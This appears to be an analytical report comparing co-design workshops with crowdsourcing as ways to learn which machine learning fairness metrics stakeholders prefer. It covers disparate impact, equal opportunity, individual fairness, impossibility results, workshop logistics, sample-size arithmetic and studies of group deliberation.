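# Workshops and crowdsourcing as ways to learn what stakeholders want from machine learning systems

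## Why the people affected are asked what counts as fair

Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use machine learning systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job, a treatment or bail. Developers can build these systems to satisfy different ideas of fairness, but those ideas conflict, so some researchers ask the people affected by the decisions to choose between them. They do this in two main ways. In a co-design workshop, a facilitator brings a small group together to discuss a system and help shape it. On a crowdsourcing platform, a website where registered people do short tasks for pay, researchers post questions that hundreds of people can answer separately within days.

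The best-known platform was Amazon Mechanical Turk. It opened in late 2005 and once had more than 500,000 workers signed up, according to *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026). Kauffman, who worked on the platform full-time, lists surveys among the tasks. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) reported that Amazon would close it permanently on 30 September 2026. Researchers who recruit this way now have to use other platforms, such as Prolific.

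### From past cases to fairness metrics

A developer starts with records of past cases. In hiring, each record holds what the employer knew about an applicant, such as education, skills and job history, and whether the applicant was hired. A learning procedure adjusts the numbers inside a statistical model so that its outputs match the recorded outcomes as often as possible. For a new applicant, the model then predicts either a yes or no, or a probability that the employer turns into a yes or no by setting a cut-off.

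A model is trained only on the record of past decisions. If managers favoured White applicants, a model that fits their decisions well will favour those applicants too. Deleting race from the data does not fix this, because other entries, such as an address, can stand in for it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such entries redundant encodings.

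Developers commonly judge a model by its accuracy, the share of predictions that match the recorded outcome. A fairness metric is computed from the same predictions, and two of the most common fairness metrics compare groups.

The disparate impact ratio is the favourable-decision rate of a disadvantaged group divided by that of an advantaged group. A ratio of 1 means equal rates. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) count a ratio of 0.8 or less as disparate impact. They took both the ratio and this threshold from US employment practice.

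The equal opportunity ratio is the same comparison, made only among people who merited the favourable decision. Hardt and colleagues proposed the underlying idea because they saw two faults in comparing overall rates. An employer could equalise the rates by choosing qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other. And if the groups really differ in the outcome, requiring equal rates rules out even a perfect predictor. In their lending example, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to. The criterion sets no requirement for people who would default.

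*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defines individual fairness as treating similar people similarly, without reference to groups. To make "similar" exact, someone first assigns every pair of people a distance, from 0 for people who are alike for the purpose at hand up to 1. The model is fair if the chances it gives any two people differ by no more than their distance. Two applicants at distance 0.1 may have selection chances of 60% and 70%, but not 50% and 70%.

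The hard part is setting the distances between people. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) describes a company with two posts and three eligible applicants, one with a bachelor's degree and a year's experience, another with a master's degree and a year's experience. No statistic in the file gives the distance between these two. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the distances, or a civil rights organisation to propose them, and wanted them to be public and open to discussion.

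### Ten applicants and two models

Suppose five Black people and five White people applied for jobs, and the employer hired two of the Black applicants and four of the White applicants. This example is modelled on the tables that Yokota and Nakao (2025) showed to 837 crowdworkers in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*. For now, the employer's past choice will serve as the test of merit.

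Model 1 selects the four hired White applicants and one of the two hired Black applicants. Model 2 selects the four hired White applicants, both hired Black applicants, and two Black applicants whom the employer turned down. The last column below adds a third model, which reproduces the employer's record exactly.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Exact copy of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants selected | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
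| Black applicants selected | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Accuracy | 9/10 | 8/10 | 10/10 |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Equal opportunity ratio | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Model 1 makes one mistake, on a Black applicant. Model 2 makes two mistakes but scores perfectly on both group metrics. The exact copy makes no mistakes and scores perfectly on equal opportunity, but it scores well below 0.8 on disparate impact, so better prediction alone would not end the disagreement.

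Individual fairness complicates things further. Suppose the six hired applicants have high expertise, the other four have low expertise, and only expertise should count. Model 1 then rejects one qualified person while selecting five others with the same expertise. Model 2 selects two of the four low-expertise applicants and rejects the other two, one of whom is White and could reasonably object. Yokota and Nakao measure individual fairness by dividing the number of high-expertise applicants a model selects by the total number of applicants. They call this counterfactual fairness, although that term usually refers to whether a decision would have changed had the person belonged to another group. Model 1 scores 0.5 and Model 2 scores 0.6, the maximum in this example. Their formula doesn't penalize choosing arbitrarily among the less qualified, so it captures only half of what Dwork and colleagues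 meant.

If the two extra Black applicants in Model 2 had high expertise all along, and the employer had turned them down out of prejudice, the model's two "errors" would be corrections. Feldman and colleagues point out that lower accuracy may be the desired result where the accuracy came from past discrimination. Someone therefore has to choose between the models, because no calculation can determine which is better. The choice depends partly on facts that the table does not contain, and partly on how much wrongly rejecting an applicant matters compared with wrongly selecting one.

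### Why neither mathematics nor law makes the choice

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that in most cases no model can satisfy three proposed conditions for fairness at once. They studied scores that estimate a probability, such as a defendant's risk of re-arrest. The first condition is calibration, which requires, for example, that 30% of the people in each group who get a score of 0.3 turn out to be re-arrested. The other two are balance conditions. People who are later re-arrested should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who are not.

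The core of the proof takes a few lines. Let *p* be the fraction of a group who are re-arrested. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to *p*. Balance makes the average score of the re-arrested some number *x* in both groups, and the average score of the rest some number *y* in both groups. So

*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which rearranges to *y* = *p*(1 − *x* + *y*).

If *p* differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when *y* = 0 and *x* = 1, which means that every score is exactly right. So unless prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, at least one condition fails. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conditions can hold approximately only when prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. Among the ten applicants, *p* (here the fraction hired) is 0.4 for one group and 0.8 for the other, so any imperfect score would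 break at least one of the three conditions.

This problem arose in practice with COMPAS, a tool that gives US courts risk scores for defendants. ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as higher-risk more often than White ones. Other analysts replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues interpret the critics' finding as a failure of balance and the defenders' finding as evidence of calibration. Their theorem explains how the two sides could both be right, but they decline to recommend which condition should be given up.

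The law leaves more open about what counts as fair than engineers sometimes assume. The 0.8 threshold comes from federal guidelines on employee selection. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) reprints their text and warns in its title against equating the rule with disparate impact. Under the guidelines, agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Smaller gaps can also count, and where the numbers are too small to be reliable, as they surely would be with ten applicants, agencies may look at a longer period. Even a proven disparate impact may be lawful if the employer can show business necessity.

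The official standard is also changing. In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, gave up discrimination cases that rest on disparate impact (Appel, *FTC pares back disparate impact*, 2026). According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the agency said that such cases exceed its authority without proof of intent and in effect force companies to decide by race. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which regulates hiring, sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on unintended discrimination, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Engineers still compute the ratio. For example, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tests hiring software against the 0.80 threshold.

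A legislature, a court, or by default the developer could choose the definition of fairness instead of the people affected. Those people are asked partly because a metric meant to protect a group may not be what its members want. *Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical* (Peng, Naecker and colleagues, 2020) points out that strict parity comes with trade-offs the group may reject, and suggests finding out what the group prefers before fixing a definition.

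### Who the stakeholders are

A stakeholder is anyone who uses, is responsible for, or is affected by a system's decisions, directly or through someone else. *Stakeholder-in-the-Loop Fair Decisions* (Nakao and Yokota, 2023) sorts stakeholders into four groups: experts inside the organisation, direct recipients of decisions, indirect recipients, and regulators. Most of the examples below come from that paper, but this report adds the recruiter example.

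| Decision | Expert inside the organisation | Direct recipient | Indirect recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Loan officer | Loan applicant | Applicant's business partners |
| Bail or sentencing | Judge | Defendant | Defendant's local community |
| Diagnosis | Doctor | Patient | Insurance company |
| Hiring | Recruiter | Job candidate | Placement agency |

The experts include the IT staff who build and run the system as well as the professionals who use it, which may be why Nakao and Yokota refer to five stakeholders instead of four in their conclusion. Regulators check the organisation's decisions from outside. Nakao and Yokota use the word "regulator" broadly, to include both the European Commission and ProPublica.

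The paper then describes what each group would probably call fair. IT staff may consider decisions fair if they match past data, while a loan officer may trust decisions that fit experience, such as a habit of approving people who work for big companies. A judge wants accurate predictions, but a defendant cares more about not being wrongly marked as dangerous and so wants few false positives. (The paper says "maximize" here, evidently by mistake.) An insurer does not want to pay to treat a disease the patient does not have. A placement agency earns a commission on each hire, so it wants few qualified candidates turned away.

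These are sensible guesses, but Nakao and Yokota mostly deduce them from what each party stands to gain. What people want from a system can differ from what they think is fair, and the only way to find out where is to ask them.

By the same reasoning, the stakeholder groups would disagree about which model to use for the ten applicants, and the applicants, who are the direct recipients, might disagree among themselves. IT staff who value agreement with the record would choose Model 1. The agency would choose Model 2, which rejects nobody whom the employer had hired. A regulator who applied the four-fifths rule would also choose Model 2, as would the qualified Black applicant whom Model 1 rejects. The White applicant whom Model 2 passes over in favour of two people no better qualified might not. Nakao and Yokota hold that a social decision should ideally be one that all stakeholders consider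 fair, but that looks hard to achieve even with ten applicants.

### The case for moving from workshops to platforms

Nakao and Yokota devote only two paragraphs of their paper to how researchers should collect so many differing views.

1. The stakeholders in a decision system are diverse, and it is difficult to gather them in one place.
2. Only a limited number of people can take part in a workshop.
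3. So workshops offer only limited scale as a way to learn what people prefer.
4. Platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Prolific give access to more diverse people than those who can meet in one place.

They conclude by adopting crowdsourcing. The conclusion needs one more premise, which they do not state:

5. Scale, in the sense of how many and how varied the people are who answer, is what matters most in elicitation, that is, in drawing out what people prefer.

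A reader could accept the first four premises and still reject the fifth, believing that a dozen people who understand a trade-off are a better guide than a thousand who don't. The stated premises also have weaknesses. The second is true of any single workshop, but an organiser with enough money can hold twenty. The first is about stakeholders and the fourth is about people, and the meaning of diversity seems to shift between them from a mix of roles to a mix of individuals, so a crowdsourcing platform might collect a thousand varied answers without one from a judge or a loan officer.

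Nakao and Yokota concede that "each method has its strength and drawbacks" but do not say what the drawbacks are. The remark follows a list of three crowdsourcing designs they had tried, so it may cover only those.

They also give workshops two different purposes. They introduce workshops as a way to mediate between stakeholders who disagree, since people there "meet in one place and discuss" the results they would prefer. They then criticize workshops for reaching too few people when the aim is to extract preferences. A method could extract preferences very well without mediating disagreements.

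## How a co-design workshop runs and why it stays small

Nakao and Yokota's first two premises are that stakeholders are hard to gather in one place and that few people can attend a workshop. They give no figures for either, but they cite two projects as examples of the workshop approach. One, a year-long food-donation project, had 23 participants. The other, by Woodruff, Fox and colleagues (2018), had 44, and their paper, *A Qualitative Exploration of Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, describes the method in enough detail to show where the limits come from.

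### Five workshops in the San Francisco Bay Area

Woodruff and colleagues wanted to hear from people whom American society has traditionally marginalised by race or class. In the summer of 2016 they paid a recruitment firm to send a screening questionnaire to Bay Area residents in its database, and chose 44 adults from those who replied. They held five workshops: two for people with no degree and a household income below the local living wage, one for Black women, one for Black or mixed-race men and women, and one for Hispanic or Latino men and women. The participants included a line cook, a correctional officer and a special education instructor. All received at least the local living wage for their time.

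Each workshop lasted five hours and had between 6 and 11 participants, two researchers as facilitators, and a visual anthropologist who documented the day. It opened with an icebreaker about discrimination and privilege. The facilitators then explained briefly what algorithms are and how they can treat people unfairly, and the group discussed it. After a meal came three scenarios:

- A man visiting a newspaper's website sees advertisements for high-paying jobs, while a woman visiting the same site sees low-wage work.
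- A search engine's suggested search terms stereotype Black men and children as criminals.
- A restaurant review and map application leaves out businesses in neighbourhoods with high crime rates.

The group gave its first reactions to each scenario, and the facilitators sometimes added a complication, such as a different possible cause. Participants then spent ten minutes alone working out what they would do if they were in charge at the technology company. They could write, draw or perform their answers, and everyone then presented one. The researchers later interviewed 11 participants for about an hour each, choosing those who had seemed particularly engaged.

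Most participants had never heard of algorithmic unfairness, but most had long experience of discrimination and immediately connected the two. They commonly blamed unrepresentative programmers, prejudiced internet users and the news media, and seldom mentioned the training data. Even when they thought the cause lay outside the company, most expected the company to act. Most also trusted human decisions more than algorithmic ones. Participants largely saw small statistical gaps between groups as natural imperfections, so they and an auditor might disagree about whether a disparate impact ratio of 0.95 is worth discussing.

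The workshops produced reasons and remedies, reported with words like "most" and "a few" instead of counts. They did not produce a preference between fairness metrics, because nobody asked participants for one. Woodruff and colleagues warn that they explored the beliefs of these 44 people and that the findings do not generalise to the populations the participants came from, which they estimate together make up 40% to 50% of the United States. They add that the term they used with participants, "algorithmic discrimination", may have influenced the answers, and that the research team was entirely White and college-educated. The setting may also have had an influence, since participants discussed what technology companies owe them in a Google building and knew that Google was involved.

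### Speaking time and staff

Split equally among an average of 8.8 people, a five-hour workshop allows each person at most 34 minutes of speaking time. The three silent exercises reduce that to 31 minutes. If the meal and the facilitators' talking took another 90 minutes in total, each person had about 20 minutes for three scenarios and two general discussions.

Other organisers have divided the time differently. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) describes four workshops in Montréal for researchers, industry practitioners and civil-society advocates. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) sets out a method that hospitals can copy. In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues worked with employees of Kiva, an American non-profit through whose website individuals lend small sums to borrowers around the world. The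 last column of the table below shows the length of the workshop divided by the size of the group.

| Workshops | People in all | People per group | Length | Equal share each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodruff and colleagues | 44 | 6–11 | 5 hours | 27–50 minutes |
| *Co-Producing AI* | 20 | 5–9 | 3 hours | 20–36 minutes |
| Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues | 9 | 2–4 | 2 hours, in two sessions | 30–60 minutes |
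| *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* | about 30 (recommended) | 5–10 | 1 hour | 6–12 minutes |

A co-design workshop can include more people. One of the three workshops in *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (2026) had 43 participants, but the organisers divided them into five groups, so it was in effect five small workshops.

People also don't share the talking time equally. Fay, Garrod and Carletta (2000), in *Group Discussion as Interactive Dialogue or as Serial Monologue*, cite earlier findings that in discussions among ten or more people, the top four or five speakers produce most of the talk. To test how this affects influence, they put 150 students into groups of five or ten to discuss a case of plagiarism for about 20 minutes. Each student ranked 13 issues by importance to the case before the discussion, and again afterwards based on what the group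 had said and agreed. In groups of five, students' second rankings agreed most with those of the people they had exchanged the most turns with, and the most talkative member had no special influence. In groups of ten, the most talkative member's rankings were the closest match, and exchanging more turns with someone made no particular difference.

The second ranking measured what students thought the group had concluded, so it does not prove that the dominant speaker changed anyone's own opinion. The groups also had no facilitator. Going round the table, as Woodruff and colleagues did, should give quieter people a turn. Still, if an organiser doubles a group from five to ten, the extra people may mostly listen.

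Three people facilitating for five hours adds up to 15 staff hours per workshop, or 75 for all five workshops, before any planning or analysis. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026) reports a higher ratio of staff to participants, with five facilitators for 13 people over two days, after a trial run with three other young adults and a review by six experts. To include as many participants as the 837 crowdworkers in Yokota and Nakao's hiring study, Woodruff and colleagues would have needed about 95 workshops of the same size and more than 1,400 staff hours, roughly eight months of full-time work for one person. They would also have had to pay participants for over 4,000 hours. The total would be a lot of money for a research project, but not for a large bank deciding how to lend.

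### Getting people into the room

Woodruff and colleagues offer little support for the premise that diverse stakeholders are hard to gather, because they never tried to gather them. They separated the groups by race and income, and no recruiter or loan officer took part as a stakeholder. Nakao himself had already helped run workshops with loan officers and data scientists, who wanted different things. Only the data scientists needed information on sensitive attributes such as race, while the loan officers wanted a way to tell the data scientists which attributes looked questionable. However, these two groups work in the same industry, which makes them easier to bring together than a more diverse set of stakeholders.

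Scheduling the Kiva workshops was difficult even though all the participants worked for one organisation and joined by video. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues had collaborated with Kiva for about five years, and a partner there circulated their invitation. Nine employees from five departments took part. The researchers wanted each workshop to mix employees who knew the borrowers, the lenders, and the local organisations that support borrowers, but the workshops ran during the working day and they could not always schedule that mix. Kiva's leadership preferred shorter meetings, so the researchers split each workshop into two one-hour sessions.

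No lenders or borrowers took part. For privacy reasons the researchers had no access to information about lenders, and inviting borrowers from dozens of countries raised problems of logistics, language and ethics. Employees spoke for both groups. One proposed rotating loans through the best positions on the site, as a farmers' market moves its vendors between stalls. Another worried about "playing God" by deciding for lenders which loans deserve attention. Staff who deal with borrowers' problems every week may describe them well, but an employee who wants lenders to keep coming back does not have the same stake as a borrower whose loan goes unfunded. The researchers acknowledge this gap and leave it to future work.

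In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 projects that involved outsiders in developing AI, and interviewed five researchers who had run such projects. In most of the 37 projects, researchers recruited the participants, usually through organisations. They tended to recruit people who would use the system or who supplied and labelled its data. Some left out people less directly connected to the system, such as patients in a project on a tool for healthcare workers.

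The five interviewees gave several reasons why these workshops stay small. Funders support this work less readily than defence projects, and community organisations need payment for their staff's time as well as their members'. Some communities distrust universities because of how universities have treated them. All five interviewees relied heavily on personal contacts, and one had a colleague who cold-emailed dozens of local non-profits without starting a single collaboration. Another interviewee left out an entire group of stakeholders because the approvals and logistics could have added years to the study, but later thought that even a small, biased sample of them would have been better than none.

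Kim and colleagues already knew of the people they interviewed, and most of the interviews were about long partnerships, not one-day events. Woodruff and colleagues avoided many of these obstacles by paying a recruitment firm that already had a database. The difficulty of recruiting therefore depends on whom a researcher needs. A recruitment firm can find residents with low incomes, but it would struggle to find the defendants whom one court has scored with a particular tool, or one lender's borrowers.

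People who have agreed to come may also stay away. Munarini (2025), in *When no one shows up (at first)*, describes three workshops on fairness in automated hiring. Fourteen people came to the one for AI practitioners and eleven to one of the two for young people. Ten people registered for the other youth workshop, but only one person was there when it was due to start. Munarini waited, and three more arrived within forty minutes, but two of them had never registered, so only two of the ten who signed up came.

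Munarini had offered no payment. To protect participants' privacy, the registration form had not asked for contact details, so nobody could send a reminder. The two better-attended workshops were part of larger events. By contrast, in *Virtual Versus In-Person Focus Groups* (Rupert, Poehlman and colleagues, 2017), a recruitment firm enrolled 16 people with type 2 diabetes for two in-person groups. Each was due $75, and 15 came. The comparison is loose because the topics and the people differed, but it suggests that low turnout has more to do with money and organisation than with workshops themselves.

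The four participants differed in gender, profession and region of origin. Munarini thought their discussion was richer than it would have been in the planned small groups, and concluded that diversity of participants matters more than their number. But this is an organiser's own impression of a session that nearly failed, and the paper does not compare what the three groups produced.

### Reading what people said

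Woodruff and colleagues had 25 hours of workshops and about 11 hours of interviews to analyze. They closely reviewed the transcripts and videos, grouped quotations and clips, made short films about the main themes, and repeatedly revised their categories. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues had only six hours of audio, 126 slides and the facilitator's notes. One author did the first round of coding (labelling each passage by topic).

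The work of interpreting what participants say limits how many workshops a study can run. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* repeats the advice that a sample should be small enough to permit a "deep, case-oriented analysis" of each person's account. Ninety-five workshops would produce 475 hours of recordings. Software can transcribe them cheaply, but a person still has to judge how each account relates to the system being designed, such as how a childhood memory of a mother's arrest on the way to daycare relates to a search engine.

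### What small numbers cost

Suppose that a group makes up a fraction *q* of the population and that an organiser draws *n* people at random. Each draw misses the group with probability 1 − *q*, so the chance that nobody from the group attends is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If a group makes up 5% of the population, a meeting of 10 people has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of including none of its members. With 44 people, the chance falls to about 10%. The organiser needs 59 people to bring it below 5%, or about seven workshops of the size that Woodruff and colleagues held.

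Hearing a view from one person may not be enough, since a single remark is easy to dismiss as a personal quirk. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a random sample of 44 people has about a 35% chance of including no more than one member. *Supporting thinking on sample sizes for thematic analyses* (Fugard and Potts, 2015) presents a planning tool based on this kind of reasoning. If one person in ten holds a view and a researcher wants an 80% chance of hearing it at least twice, the tool gives a sample size of 29. With 29 participants, there is a 5% chance of hearing the view from nobody and a 15% chance of hearing it from exactly one person. These figures also assume that everyone who holds the view says so, which may not happen in 20 minutes in a room with two or three dominant speakers.

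Estimating how common a view is takes many more people than hearing it once. If a share *s* of a random sample prefers one model, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*).

For a share near one half, the 95% margin of error is about 0.98/√*n*, or 15 percentage points for 44 people and 3.4 for 837. If 24 of 44 people (55%) preferred Model 2 of the two hiring models in the ten-applicant example, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 69%, so the organiser could not say which model most people favoured. If 55% of 837 people preferred it, the range would be about 52% to 58%, a clear but narrow majority.

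The margin of error given for the workshops is too small, because the formula assumes that people answer independently, and people who have spent five hours talking to each other do not. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of participants, *n*, by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the group size and *r* is the correlation between the answers of people in the same group. With groups of nine and a correlation of only 0.1, a figure chosen here for illustration, 44 participants tell the researcher about as much as 24 people asked separately, and the margin of error grows to 20 points.

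Both formulas also assume random sampling, but neither Woodruff and colleagues nor Yokota and Nakao chose participants at random. The 3.4-point margin of error for 837 crowdworkers therefore covers only random sampling error. It leaves out selection bias, the error that arises when participants differ from the people they are meant to represent. A larger sample does not reduce this bias.

### Choosing participants on purpose

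Researchers who run workshops have a good answer to this arithmetic, because they choose whom to invite. *How to use and assess qualitative research methods* describes purposive sampling, in which researchers decide beforehand which kinds of people they need to cover the differences that matter. Woodruff and colleagues, for example, held a workshop for Black women. An organiser who cares about a group that makes up 5% of the population can invite two of its members. In *(I Can't Get No) Saturation*, van Rijnsoever (2017) simulated populations holding a variety of views and counted how many people a researcher must consult to hear every view at least once. Picking each person for what they could add took significantly fewer people than picking at random.

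The researcher has to know in advance who could add something, though. Woodruff and colleagues selected participants by race, income and education, and gave some weight to occupation. If disability or immigration status also shapes how people see these systems, it was a matter of chance whether any participant could say so. For such unforeseen differences, the missed-group formula still gives a fair estimate of the risk of missing a group.

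Braun and Clarke (2016), in *(Mis)conceptualising themes*, a reply to Fugard and Potts, raise a more basic objection to counting. They compare a theme to a cake, which the researcher makes out of what people said. In their view, Fugard and Potts treat themes as diamonds scattered in the sand, so that a longer walk finds more of them. Braun and Clarke judge a theme by how well it answers the research question, and frequency is only one consideration. "Bigger isn't necessarily better," they write, because a researcher with too much material may treat all of it superficially.

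The defenders of small samples have a point about studies like that of Woodruff and colleagues. It is useful to learn that people connect a search suggestion with being stopped by the police, whether 5% or 50% of them do. But Nakao and Yokota wanted to extract preferences about models and integrate them into a decision that everyone could accept. An employer choosing between Model 1 and Model 2 for thousands of applicants needs to know why a rejected White applicant might object to Model 2, and a workshop is a good way to find out. The employer also needs to know roughly how many people share the objection, and *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (2026) states that qualitative research does not aim to estimate such quantities. For that purpose, the defenders of small samples and Nakao and Yokota do not really disagree, and the premise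 that workshops offer limited scale holds.

Even a researcher who only wants to understand people's reasons needs more than one small meeting when the stakeholders are varied. The same guide reports that in a fairly uniform group, most themes appear within 12 interviews. Nakao and Yokota's four kinds of stakeholder differ widely, so interviewing 12 of each would take 48 people, slightly more than Woodruff and colleagues recruited from the public alone.

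### Whether video or repetition removes the limits

Participants don't have to travel to a meeting held by video. In the diabetes study, Rupert and colleagues ran two groups in person, two by video and two by text chat, with the same moderator and the same questions. People in the video groups spent an average of 40 minutes preparing and travelling, compared with 78 minutes for those who came in person. The online participants lived in more varied places, though many were clustered around big cities. *Insights for conducting real-time focus groups online using a web conferencing service* reports that online groups particularly interested people whose work or family commitments made it hard to attend in person.

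A video group cost about as much as an in-person one, roughly $2,700, because platform fees and webcams offset the savings on travel. Thirteen of 16 people joined by video, compared with 15 of 16 in person. That difference is too small to prove much. But *It's Like Jogging Next to the Highway*, a Dutch study of tobacco users that also lost many participants, suggests that people find it easier to skip an online meeting than an appointment at a research institute.

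Holding a workshop by video doesn't give participants more time to speak, since nine people on a call still have to take turns. *Insights for conducting real-time focus groups online* reports that communication was considerably slower online than face to face. *Dematerialized participation challenges* cites research in which online participants made shorter comments, while in face-to-face groups some people spoke at length and others stayed nearly silent. The shorter comments may mean that the discussion was more even. Other studies found that online and face-to-face groups produced material of equivalent quality.

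Repeating the workshop helps more. Twenty workshops of nine people would reach 180, and if the organiser drew them at random, the chance of missing a group that makes up 5% of the population would be about one in ten thousand. The margin of error would shrink more slowly, because halving it takes four times as many people. With 180 people it would still be at least 7 points, and more once the organiser allowed for people influencing each other within groups, so the organiser could measure only fairly large majorities.

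Meeting the same people again, as Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues did, gives each person more time to speak but doesn't increase the number of participants. Inviting new people to each workshop does, but stakeholders in different workshops don't hear each other. If a loan officer attends one workshop and a loan applicant attends another, someone who was at neither has to reconcile what they said.

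## What discussion in a room adds to people's judgements

The case for platforms depends on the number and variety of respondents mattering most in elicitation, a premise that Nakao and Yokota leave unstated. Participatory designers reject it. Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026), in *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, trace participatory design to the Scandinavian workplace democracy movement. Participatory designers want the people who must live with a technology to share power with those who design it. Many now regard everyone as an expert on their own life, and see the designer's job as helping other people to design. *Participatory AI* (2025) applies the Scandinavian approach to AI in schools, farming and manufacturing, among other fields.

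*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between involving people to make the product better and involving them because it is right in itself to include those whom a technology affects. A large sample will not satisfy someone who wants inclusion for its own sake, because filling in a questionnaire gives nobody a share in the decision. The paper also describes deliberation theory, which arose in response to mechanical ways of adding up preferences. Its supporters object that polls don't capture how people learn and revise their beliefs.

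A meeting might let people do three things that a questionnaire usually doesn't: learn about an unfamiliar subject before judging it, change their minds after hearing others, and change the question, for instance by asking whether the system should exist at all. People may not need to be in the same room to do any of this.

### Learning before judging

Most people have never had to choose a fairness metric, so researchers have to explain the metrics before asking which ones people prefer. *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2024) did this with 18 people who had no background in AI. (This is the same Nakao who argued for crowdsourcing.) Each participant spent an hour with a researcher and a program that displayed a credit-rating model's decisions. The program explained eight metrics in text and charts, and anyone puzzled by a chart could click through to the individual applicants behind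 it. Participants then ranked their three favourite metrics and gave their reasons.

| Metric | What it requires | Ranked first by |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | Equal approval rates across groups, among people alike in a relevant respect such as type of job | 7 |
| Counterfactual fairness | The same decision if the applicant had belonged to another group | 6 |
| Consistency | Similar decisions for similar applicants | 5 |
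| Equal opportunity | Equal approval rates across groups, among people with good credit | 1 |
| Equalised odds | The same, and also equal approval rates among people with bad credit | 1 |
| Demographic parity | Equal approval rates across groups | 0 |

The column adds up to 20 because two people tied counterfactual fairness and consistency for first place. Nobody put demographic parity first, although it is the idea behind the disparate impact ratio. Supporters of conditional statistical parity wanted to compare people with the same job or savings, and one of them thought that mixing people with different jobs would itself discriminate. Another participant objected that age affects credit history and employment, so comparing only people with similar histories could hide unfairness to young people.

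People gave these thoughtful answers to a technical question before any group had met. Software did much of the teaching, so a platform could offer something similar to anyone willing to spend an hour on it. Luo and colleagues had no comparison group that ranked the metrics without the teaching, so it is unclear how much the teaching mattered.

### Changing one's mind

The clearest before-and-after figures come from *Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness* (Pierson, 2017), which surveyed 87 students in two computer science classes before and after an hour's lecture with questions and discussion. The students had already read ProPublica's article on the COMPAS risk scores. The averages below are on a scale from 1 (no) to 7 (yes) and combine Pierson's separate figures for 65 men and 22 women.

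| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Should a program use gender to recommend courses if that makes it more accurate but steers women away from science? | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Should a crime-prediction program give up accuracy to remove racial disparities? | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Should programs replace judges in predicting reoffending? | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| May companies keep such programs secret? | 2.1 | 1.5 |
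| Is COMPAS unfair? | 5.4 | 5.1 |

The changes on gender, judges and secrecy were statistically significant. When asked directly, 74% of the students said at least one opinion had changed slightly, and 18% reported a larger change. But after the class, their answers were more spread out on gender in course recommendations and slightly more so on COMPAS, and the gaps between men and women did not consistently shrink.

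Views changed most on whether programs should replace judges. On that question, the lecture included a factual argument that judges share the programs' faults and also make worse and noisier predictions. Views hardly changed on how to trade accuracy against racial disparity, the question closest to choosing between the two hiring models. Pierson suggests that views on factual matters may be easier to change than ideas of fairness. If so, organisers may find that discussion does not bring stakeholders to one definition of fairness.

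The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the discussion from that of the lecture or of answering the same questions twice. Pierson both ran the survey and gave the lecture, which presented transparency as something academics fairly universally support. Some students may have accepted Pierson's view, but that can't easily explain the shift on gender, which surprised Pierson.

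van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing Perceptions of Fair Predictors for Machine Learning*, compared different ways of organising discussion. They asked 90 workers on Mechanical Turk whether a tool that predicts reoffending should use such facts as a defendant's age, race or juvenile record. A graph showed how each fact related to reoffending among 6,172 defendants in Florida. Some workers judged alone. Others joined online chats of three people, run by a bot, either with a randomly chosen leader who decided when to move on or with no leader.

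Members of groups with a leader were more likely to change their opinions than members of groups without one. The leaders were chosen at random and had no special knowledge to offer, so the way an organiser arranges a conversation may matter as well as the reasons people hear in it. More diverse groups also agreed more with the overall majority, but the question has no agreed correct answer, so this does not show that they were right. The discussions took place on a crowdsourcing platform, so people can hear each other's reasons without sharing a room.

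Luo and colleagues, who had taught people about the eight metrics, also brought them together. They formed three teams of six, deliberately mixing people who disagreed, and gave each team an hour to agree on a metric. One person did not attend. The teams went about it differently:

- One team voted out the less popular metrics, then split three against three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness.
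- Another asked each member to present a top three and then checked whether anyone had changed their mind. Nobody had. The team would accept only unanimous decisions, so voting failed too.
- In the team with the absent member, two people led opposing sides and took up much of the discussion. The others accepted one side's argument that the bank should remove bias first and consider employment afterwards.

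That last team had only five people, so a small group evidently doesn't guarantee an even conversation.

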